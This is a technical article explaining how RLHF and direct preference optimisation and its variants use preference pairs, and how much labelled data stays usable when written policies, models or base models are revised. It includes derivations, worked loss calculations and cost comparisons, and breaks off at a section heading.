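# The cost and data needs of preference-based alignment when policies are revised

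## Preference training and the three kinds of revision

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Training then makes the model more likely to answer in the way the judge preferred. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text from a large corpus, and usually train it on written examples before using comparisons. They use comparisons because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is far easier for people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

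Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses human comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores any response, then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

Both methods use labels, each a judgement about which of two responses is better. People give each label under the written rules in force at the time, about responses from a particular model. Developers later rewrite the rules, train the model further, and occasionally replace the base model. How much of the old data remains usable depends on which of these changes they made.

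### A preference pair and its label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) includes two responses that would form such a pair if one were labelled as better. They are a model's outputs, before and after a change of rules, to a user who says that severe anxiety is affecting their work and relationships, that they sometimes cannot sleep or focus, and asks what they could do to feel better. One response apologises, declines to help with mental health issues and refers the user to a professional. The other expresses sympathy, suggests breathing exercises and talking to friends or family, recommends a professional if the anxiety persists, and mentions a helpline in case of crisis.

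If the rules require the model to avoid mental health entirely, the refusal should be labeled as preferred. If they allow constructive, supportive advice, the second answer should be labeled as preferred instead, even though the prompt and both responses are unchanged.

The people who apply such rules are mostly contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 of them through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, for InstructGPT, an early assistant built from GPT-3. For the final evaluations, the team instructed labellers to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. Labellers could rank a much more helpful answer higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not on high-stakes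 subjects such as therapy and medical advice. So a labeller who saw some small risk in the breathing exercises would probably have had to prefer the refusal. But when the team collected its training data, it had asked labellers to put helpfulness first, which favours the other answer. Ouyang and colleagues write that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project", so this pair could have received opposite labels in two phases of it.

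Labellers can disagree even when their instructions are detailed; InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When instructions are vague, labellers can also introduce preferences that nobody asked for. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which some annotators, ranking responses to requests about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Fixing such a problem often means relabelling or collecting new data.

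Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that both responses were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, so even the preferred response was one the model should not have written. Both were safe in 47%, and in the remaining 18% only the preferred response was safe.

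### The three stages of RLHF

InstructGPT set the pattern that later work describes, and its dataset sizes show where the human effort goes.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good answers to prompts, and the developers train the base model to imitate those answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage. The resulting model follows instructions fairly well, and its responses are worth comparing.

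In the second stage, labellers compare responses and the developers fit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues had about 33,000 training prompts, and labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the pairs far outnumber the prompts, but pairs from the same prompt are not independent evidence. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

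The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the supportive answer about anxiety a score of 1.5 and the refusal 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that a labeller would choose the supportive answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. This loss is 0.31 for a label favouring the supportive answer and 1.31 for a label favouring the refusal. The label favouring the refusal also has about 2.7 times as strong an effect on the score difference, because it contradicts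 the reward model's current prediction. Labels from an abandoned rule also have a strong effect on a reward model trained on the new rule, because they contradict its predictions.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero. A reward model cannot learn from comparisons alone where acceptable answers end and unacceptable ones begin.

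The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this and no human labels at all. To stop the model from chasing high scores into strange text, they subtracted a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. For a prompt x and response y the quantity to maximise is, leaving out an optional term for pretraining data,

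$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The InstructGPT value was 0.02.

During this third stage, the reward model scores responses that no person has compared. It can do that reasonably well while they resemble the ones labellers saw. As training changes the model being trained, its responses resemble those less and less, which is called distribution shift. DPO has no such stage because it puts the Bradley-Terry formula into the model's own loss, but it also learns from responses sampled earlier.

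### Two meanings of "policy"

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever turns a situation into an action. A language model turns a prompt into a response, so in RLHF papers "the policy" is the model. Ouyang and colleagues use the word this way throughout. Mu and colleagues use it for documents. Their "content policy" defines which requests count as unsafe, and their "behavior policy" sets out how the model should respond to each kind. The two senses can appear within a few lines of each other, as they do in *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026), a later presentation of the work with the anxiety example. Its algorithm uses π with one subscript for the new written rules and π with another for the model.

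Here "written policy" means the document that describes how the model should behave. Annotators apply it, and so can AI judges, which are language models that label or grade responses. "The model" means the language model in training. "Policy" has its reinforcement learning sense only in the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy". On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model or a recent version of it, and off-policy data come from other models or older versions. An on-policy response may well violate the written policy.

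### What each revision makes stale

A stored pair has three parts that can go out of date, and the three kinds of revision affect them differently.

| Revision | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written policy changes | Usable, but new rules may cover subjects that no stored prompt raises | Still usable as text, though both may now break the rules | May be wrong |
| The model changes between training rounds | Usable, though it may have become too easy | Less and less like what the model now writes | Still valid for the two old responses |
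| A new base model replaces the old one | Usable | Written by a different model, perhaps with different habits | Still valid for the two old responses |

**The written policy changes.** Mu and colleagues treat this as normal. They describe a production chatbot whose developers periodically fine-tune it "to align to an updated behavior specification", and warn that human safety data can become outdated as guidelines change. OpenAI's main written policy is the Model Spec, a public document on intended model behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Model Spec aims to guide AI behavior* describes it as a guideline for the researchers and "AI trainers" who generate RLHF data, so it bears directly on labels. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. Some added subjects. The October 2025 revision extended the section on self-harm to signs of delusions and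 mania, and the December one added a section of principles for users under 18. An old collection may contain few prompts on either subject, however good its labels were.

When a changed rule affects an old pair, reversing the label is often wrong. The old winner may now break the rules, but that does not mean the old loser obeys them, which Sen Sharma and colleagues call the false dichotomy problem. For example, if a new rule required every answer about severe anxiety to first ask whether the user is in immediate danger, neither of the two answers above would comply, so either label would mark a non-compliant answer as preferred. The Llama 2 figures suggest that such pairs could be numerous in safety data, because many pairs already had two unsafe responses under the rules at the time.

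**The model changes between rounds.** Meta collected its Llama 2 preference data in 14 batches on a weekly schedule. The first held 5,561 comparisons, the last held 249,356, and all 14 totaled about 1.4 million. The team trained five successive RLHF versions of the model as the data came in. Meta bought new comparisons before each round because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the model's responses move away from the ones the reward model learned from. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) similarly explains that a reward model trained on an initial model's mostly low-scoring outputs becomes unreliable at high scores, where the improved model's outputs now fall. The survey calls repeated rounds of annotation effective but expensive and slow.

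Anthropic used the same approach, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls "iterated online RLHF". The team gathered comparisons on its newer models, then trained a fresh model at each iteration. Crowdworkers clearly preferred these models to those trained on the fixed, earlier dataset.

A comparison that a labeller judged correctly in the first week is still correct in the fourteenth, but it is no longer informative about the choices the model now faces. New comparisons are difficult to label because two responses from a good model are hard to tell apart. Over the Llama 2 batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on only about 55% of such pairs, compared with 81% of pairs where one response was significantly better.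 The prompts also had to change, and Meta's annotators moved from fairly simple ones to harder ones as the model improved.

**A new base model replaces the old one.** The argument about stale responses applies here too, perhaps more strongly. Lambert uses "on-policy" for preference data from the current family of models, reasoning that models write differently and that pairs from a closely related model are more dependable for training. A new base model may not be closely related to the old one. There is less evidence on how much this matters, and some of it is encouraging. Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from open-source datasets, largely about text its own models had not written, to the training data for its reward models. It saw no harm and kept them. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model to train models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, so one set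 of comparisons served all three. But those three models shared the GPT-3 architecture, and Meta also had 1.4 million comparisons of its own. Neither case tests what happens when a developer changes the base model and relies on the old pairs alone.

In practice the revisions overlap. OpenAI updated its GPT-5 Instant model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, then expanded the mental health guidance in the Model Spec on 27 October. The document can also change first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training may lag behind updates to the document. Sometimes a better model makes a rule unnecessary. The Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering hard calculation problems, but newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. To sort old pairs after a year of such changes, a developer needs to know which version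 of the written policy the labeller applied to each pair and which model wrote the responses.

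## How direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses

For each preference pair, a developer using DPO computes the probability of both responses under the model and under the reference model, then adjusts the model so that the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the objective that RLHF already used. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and shows why DPO needs no reward model and why its training logs can be misleading.

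### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a given prompt x, the last stage of RLHF looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{model}}}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

This is the penalised reward, averaged over the model's responses. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact formula for its maximum, which researchers knew before DPO.

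Take the reference model's probability for each possible response and multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so that responses with high rewards gain weight. The products no longer add up to 1, so divide each of them by their total, Z(x):

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To check that p* is the best possible model, solve this equation for r(x,y) and substitute the answer into the objective, which becomes

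$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p^*\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Because Z(x) does not depend on the model being trained, the objective is highest when that model equals p*.

Nobody can compute p* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by turning the formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the best model:

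$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label that contains no reward model and no Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training where p* stood and minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, just as one would when fitting a reward model. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the dispreferred one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the loss for one pair is

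$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under the model being trained and under the reference model. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A model can compute this in one pass over the text, so training involves no sampling.

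Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written as a log-ratio after adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Adding this amount changes neither the predicted labels nor the best model, so the log-ratio form is no more restrictive than a separate reward model. The derivation assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labels correctly. DPO matches RLHF only at the exact optimum, which a training run on a limited set of pairs may never reach.

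### A worked example

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the user with severe anxiety, the written policy favours the supportive answer over the refusal. The reference model gives the supportive answer a log-probability of −42 and the refusal −40, so the refusal is about seven times as probable. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The formula therefore gives each possible label a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Every DPO run that begins from its own reference model has this initial loss.

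After some training, the model gives the supportive answer a log-probability of −40 and the refusal −41. With β at 0.1, the supportive answer's term in the loss is 0.1 × (−40 + 42) = 0.2, and the refusal's is 0.1 × (−41 + 40) = −0.1. The margin is the difference between these terms, 0.3. The probability of the label is now σ(0.3), or 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. The loss has fallen only modestly, but the model's behaviour has changed a lot, because the supportive answer is now 2.7 times as probable as the refusal.

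If a new version of the written policy tells the model to leave mental health to professionals, the developer reverses the label and computes the loss from the same four log-probabilities. The margin becomes −0.3 and the loss becomes 0.854, which is higher than the loss before any training.

The gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. Writing $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the two terms in the loss, it is

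$$\nabla L = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\left[ \nabla \log p_{\text{model}}(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p_{\text{model}}(y_l \mid x) \right]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. The factor in front of it is the probability the formula assigns to the opposite label, so pairs the model already orders correctly count for less. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.43 for a pair with a margin of 0.3, and 0.57 for the same pair with its label reversed. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a baseline that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weighting. On a summarisation task, it produced text that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

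β determines how far the model has to move to fit a given strength of preference. A margin of 1 corresponds to about 73% of labellers choosing the preferred response. With β at 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 10 to give that margin, so the preferred response has to become about 22,000 times as probable, relative to the other, as it was under the reference model. With β at 0.5 a difference of 2 is enough, which is a factor of about 7. A low β therefore lets the model travel far from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

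After a revision the developer also has to choose a reference model. If the developer keeps the original, the reversed pair starts at a loss of 0.854, and returning to the original behaviour brings the margin back to zero. If the current model becomes the reference, the loss restarts at 0.693, but β then keeps the model close to behaviour learned under the old rule. For any given margin, the log-probability gap between the refusal and the supportive answer is 3 lower than with the original reference, because the first round of training lowered it by 3.

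### When the preferred response loses probability too

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Nothing in it requires the preferred response to become more probable. Suppose that training had lowered the supportive answer from −42 to −45 and the refusal from −40 to −46:

| | Before training | Preferred response rises | Both responses fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, preferred | −42 | −40 | −45 |
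| Log-probability, dispreferred | −40 | −41 | −46 |
| Term in the loss, preferred | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Term in the loss, dispreferred | 0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.554 |

The last two columns have the same margin and the same loss, but in the last one the supportive answer has become 20 times less probable than at the start. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability must go to other responses, which does no harm if they are as good as the preferred one.

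Sometimes the responses that gain probability are much worse than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues trained small models to give one-word answers to a single prompt asking whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. They explain that a model represents each word as a vector, and this training pushes the model along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out of that difference, and the remaining direction may favour "Yes" more than "No".

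The same thing happened in a more realistic safety experiment. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each unsafe prompt and had a judge model mark refusals as preferred. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although it was meant to raise it. The rate for Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Such pairs are easy to collect by accident, because a model that is already fairly safe will often refuse both times.

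To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings of each response, the vectors that the network computes at each token before it predicts the next one. If the sums are $h_w$ and $h_l$, their similarity score is

$$\langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from across the range of scores, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the size of the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one. This could matter after a policy revision that asks for shorter answers, because it would produce many such pairs.

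In the safety experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores stopped the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals dropped again when more pairs were kept. Discarding most of the labels is cheap when a judge model supplies them, but a developer who had paid people for them would lose most of that money. The common alternative, adding a supervised term to the loss that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred response, also prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusal rates further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise reports little decline in the preferred responses when training with such a term, but includes no test of whether they would have declined without it.

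Researchers disagree about whether displacement is avoidable. Razin and colleagues found that it does not always occur, since preferred responses rose in probability on their low-scoring pairs. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses, because the average log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model equals a negative KL divergence. But that average is over all responses drawn from the reference model, and preferred responses are only a selection from them. The same work describes a second mechanism, the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already improbable response moves most of its probability to the response that is currently most likely, which may not be the preferred one.

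How much displacement matters depends on the task. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, where displacement may often be harmless. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct, so probability that shifts away from one correct response has few others to move to.

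A developer can see displacement by logging the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Rafailov and colleagues' published code returns each response's term alongside the loss, and a negative value for a preferred response means that it has become less probable than under the reference model. The check should include pairs kept out of training, since *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large falls for both responses there as well. It is also worth running early, because in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three. Someone still has to sample new responses and read them to find out where the probability went, because the logs don't record this.

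### Growing length and overconfident margins

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so length affects the margin. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a response of 100 tokens gains 2 and one of 300 tokens gains 6. *InSPO* (2025) mentions a variant called R-DPO that adds a length penalty to stop models from exploiting this. Plotting the average length of newly sampled responses over training, next to the average length of the preferred responses in the data, can show whether this is happening.

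Automated evaluation can hide the problem or make it look like progress. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In one example, GPT-4 chose a DPO model's answer about the American civil rights movement over the dataset's response, citing the answer's detail. That answer ran to the length limit and incorrectly described African Americans as the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) warns that gains in raw win rate can partly reflect length, and relies on a length-corrected win rate.

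Overfitting has a different cause. Most pairs have a single label, which does not indicate whether 73% of labellers would agree with it or all of them would. If a developer collected many labels for one pair and 73% of them favoured the same response, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of 1, and training would stop there. With one label, the loss keeps falling for as long as the margin grows. It is 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

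*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) relays Azar and colleagues' explanation that fitting a separate reward model restrains this process, and that without one DPO can drift towards giving one fixed response. The penalty for moving away from the reference model does not stop the drift. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that in DPO this penalty holds only at the optimum and does not constrain the training steps that lead there. Overfitting appears in the logs as a training loss close to zero and a margin that keeps widening, while the loss on held-out pairs levels off or rises. Rafailov and colleagues saw their dialogue model's win rate fall slightly during training and wondered whether over-optimisation was the reason.

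### What IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO change

Many researchers have modified the DPO loss. Four of the best-known variants differ in the labels they need and in whether they keep the reference model.

| Method | Labels | Reference model | Problem it was meant to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | The cost and instability of reinforcement learning |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Overfitting to near-certain labels |
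| KTO | Single ratings, good or bad | Yes | The need for paired comparisons |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | A separate supervised stage before preference training |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Mismatch between the training reward and what the model writes; length bias |

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) gives the margin a fixed target. Its loss is

$$\left( \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

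where τ plays the part of β. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5. The log-ratios in the worked example differ by 3, so the loss is 4, and it would rise again if the difference went past 5. The target comes from a different choice of reward. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry score with the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference model. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even unanimous labels exert a limited pull. Some papers write the loss with a target of 1/β instead, as Raheja and Pochhi do, which doubles the target for the same setting.

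A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO measures the target relative to the reference model's preference. With τ at 0.5, the target is 1. The reference model favoured the refusal by 2, so a model that fits the pair perfectly still favours the refusal by 1. IPO also doesn't protect against labels from an abandoned rule. Reversing the label in the worked example raises the IPO loss from 4 to 64. The gradient from a wrong label keeps growing with the model's distance from that label's target, whereas the weighting factor in DPO's gradient never exceeds 1.

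**KTO** (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only a verdict on each response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, write out its loss. Take a response's log-ratio and subtract a reference point $z_0$, the average log-ratio of responses that the model itself currently writes. The value of the response is then

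$$V = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\left(\beta\,[\text{log-ratio} - z_0]\right) & \text{if the rating is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\left(\beta\,[z_0 - \text{log-ratio}]\right) & \text{if the rating is bad} \end{cases}$$

and training raises V. By setting the two λ weights differently, a developer can make bad responses count for more than good ones, an idea from Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people weigh losses. Faye and colleagues argue that single ratings suit capable models, because telling two good responses apart takes better-qualified and more expensive annotators. Single ratings also avoid the false dichotomy that a changed rule can create, because the developer can mark both responses as bad.

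**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges supervised fine-tuning with preference training. Its loss is the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred response plus a term that compares the odds of the two responses. *ORPO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that its win rate against DPO rose with model size, but did not compare it with a wider range of preference methods.

**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) replaces the log-ratio with the model's average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin γ:

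$$-\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log p_{\text{model}}(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log p_{\text{model}}(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

Dropping the reference model addresses a mismatch that *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains. DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so it can rank a pair correctly while the model still tends to write the worse response. If training in the worked example had reached log-probabilities of only −41.5 for the supportive answer and −40.5 for the refusal, the DPO margin would be positive, at 0.1, but the refusal would still be 2.7 times as probable. Dropping the reference model also saves memory, though a footnote in *SimPO* (2024) notes that DPO can use as little if the developer runs the reference model separately from training. The reference log-probabilities for a fixed set of pairs never change during a run, so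 computing them once is enough.

The papers that proposed these methods mostly report gains over DPO, but independent comparisons have found less favourable results. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, five runs each, on identical data, and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. This difference was not significant after correction, but with so few runs, a real gain of that size remains possible.

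The ranking changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, IPO with 81.4% and KTO with 80.2%. On tests other than GSM8K, the methods differed by less than a point in either model. Li built the pairs from the model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers, so the labels were very different from those people give under a written policy. But *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reported similar results for writing product reviews, where IPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO and sometimes did noticeably worse. For a developer with a limited budget, the kind of label a method accepts is therefore a better reason to choose it than a reported gain in quality.

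### What is left after training

DPO does not change the preference pairs, so a developer can reuse them to train another model by computing new log-probabilities under a new reference model and running DPO again. Rafailov and colleagues did something close to this in their dialogue experiment. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an unrelated base model, on 170,000 of Anthropic's labelled dialogues, whose responses came from an unidentified large model. Because that model was unavailable as a reference, they first fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred responses, which brought it closer to the text in the pairs. After DPO, GPT-4 favoured Pythia's answers over the dataset's preferred responses. Old pairs can therefore train a new base model without new labels, at least when the model is small and GPT-4 is the judge.

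The run also leaves a scoring function inside the model. The two terms in the loss are rewards in the sense of the derivation, and Rafailov and colleagues call

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

the implicit reward. A developer who keeps both models can apply it to any two responses to the same prompt, including ones that no person has compared, and take the higher-scoring one as preferred. It is not suitable for comparing responses to different prompts, because the Z(x) that cancelled out of the loss differs from prompt to prompt.

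A model with a more accurate implicit reward does not always generate better responses. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared variants of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. The implicit reward of one variant predicted held-out labels best, about 8 percentage points ahead of the nearest baseline, but that variant generated worse responses than another.

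The implicit reward also depends on which responses the developer collected. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when annotators disagree, the implicit reward ranks a response by how often a random annotator would choose it over the alternatives in the dataset. In the paper's example, two equally large groups of annotators favour different responses. Raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses which of the two favoured responses ranks higher, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct this. Shirali and colleagues say that similar problems affect RLHF's reward models.

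Both limits matter after a revision. When a new base model replaces the old one, it may produce responses to which the old reference model assigned very low probability, and Raheja and Pochhi warn that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for such responses. When the written policy changes, the implicit reward still reflects the old rules. A developer can look up a stored pair and correct its label, but can correct a single judgement inside the model only by training it again.

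## Choosing between direct training and a reward model

DPO and RLHF can start from the same labelled pairs, but RLHF costs more to run. The extra cost may be worthwhile if the finished model behaves better, or if the reward model can replace human labels when the policy is revised later.

### Memory, computing time and tuning

A PPO run involves four models: the model in training, a reference model, a reward model and a critic. The critic predicts from a partly written response how well the finished one will score, and PPO uses these predictions to work out which tokens helped. DPO needs only the model in training and the reference model, and it samples no responses during training. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, therefore rate DPO as lighter on memory and much easier to implement. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to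 Agentic AI*, adds that DPO doesn't need the buffer in which PPO stores sampled responses.

A rough calculation gives the size of the difference. With 16-bit weights and the widely used Adam optimiser, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, since the optimiser keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages. A frozen model takes 2 bytes per parameter. If every model has 8 billion parameters, the totals are:

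| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory | Sampling during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, reference log-probabilities computed beforehand | 1 | 0 | 128 GB | None |
| DPO, reference model loaded | 1 | 1 | 144 GB | None |
| RLOO or GRPO | 1 | 2 | 160 GB | Several responses per prompt |
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 288 GB | At least one response per prompt |

These totals exclude the working memory for processing and generating text. Most of PPO's extra memory goes to the critic, because PPO trains the critic too. The reward model is frozen by then and can be small. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter model.

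RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are reinforcement learning methods that remove the critic, so comparing DPO with PPO alone overstates the memory needed to train with a reward model. Both methods sample several responses to each prompt and compare their scores. If three responses score 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, RLOO subtracts from each score the average of the other two, which gives 0.75, 0 and −0.75. Training then makes the first response more likely and the third less likely. GRPO instead subtracts the average of the whole group from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues relay an argument that PPO's cautious updates are unnecessary for language models because the gradient estimates are less noisy than in the problems PPO was designed for.

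Raheja and Pochhi estimate that PPO takes four to eight times as much computing time to train as DPO. Part of the difference is the number of operations. A pass through a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a training step takes about six. DPO therefore needs about eight per token of response, six for the model and two for the reference model. PPO needs about 20, or 2.5 times as many, if all four models are the same size: two for sampling, two each for the reward model, the reference model and the critic's predictions, and six each for training the model and the critic. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from sampling, which produces one token at a time and leaves the hardware partly idle.

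DPO avoids sampling only if the developer already has suitable pairs. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, wanted pairs written by the model they were training, so before running DPO they sampled eight responses to each of 7,560 prompts, or about 60,000 responses. Their PPO and GRPO runs sampled the same number. DPO still had the practical advantage that all the sampling could run beforehand as one large batch. But a developer who refreshes the pairs at every revision has to sample new responses with either method.

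Reinforcement learning takes more work to tune than DPO. The settings for DPO are β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. PPO adds a second learning rate for the critic, a limit on the size of each update and sampling settings. Bhaskar and colleagues list a single DPO learning rate for all their models. For PPO and GRPO, they list 3 × 10⁻⁷ for models that had already been through instruction training and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the rest.

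### How the models' limitations decide the result

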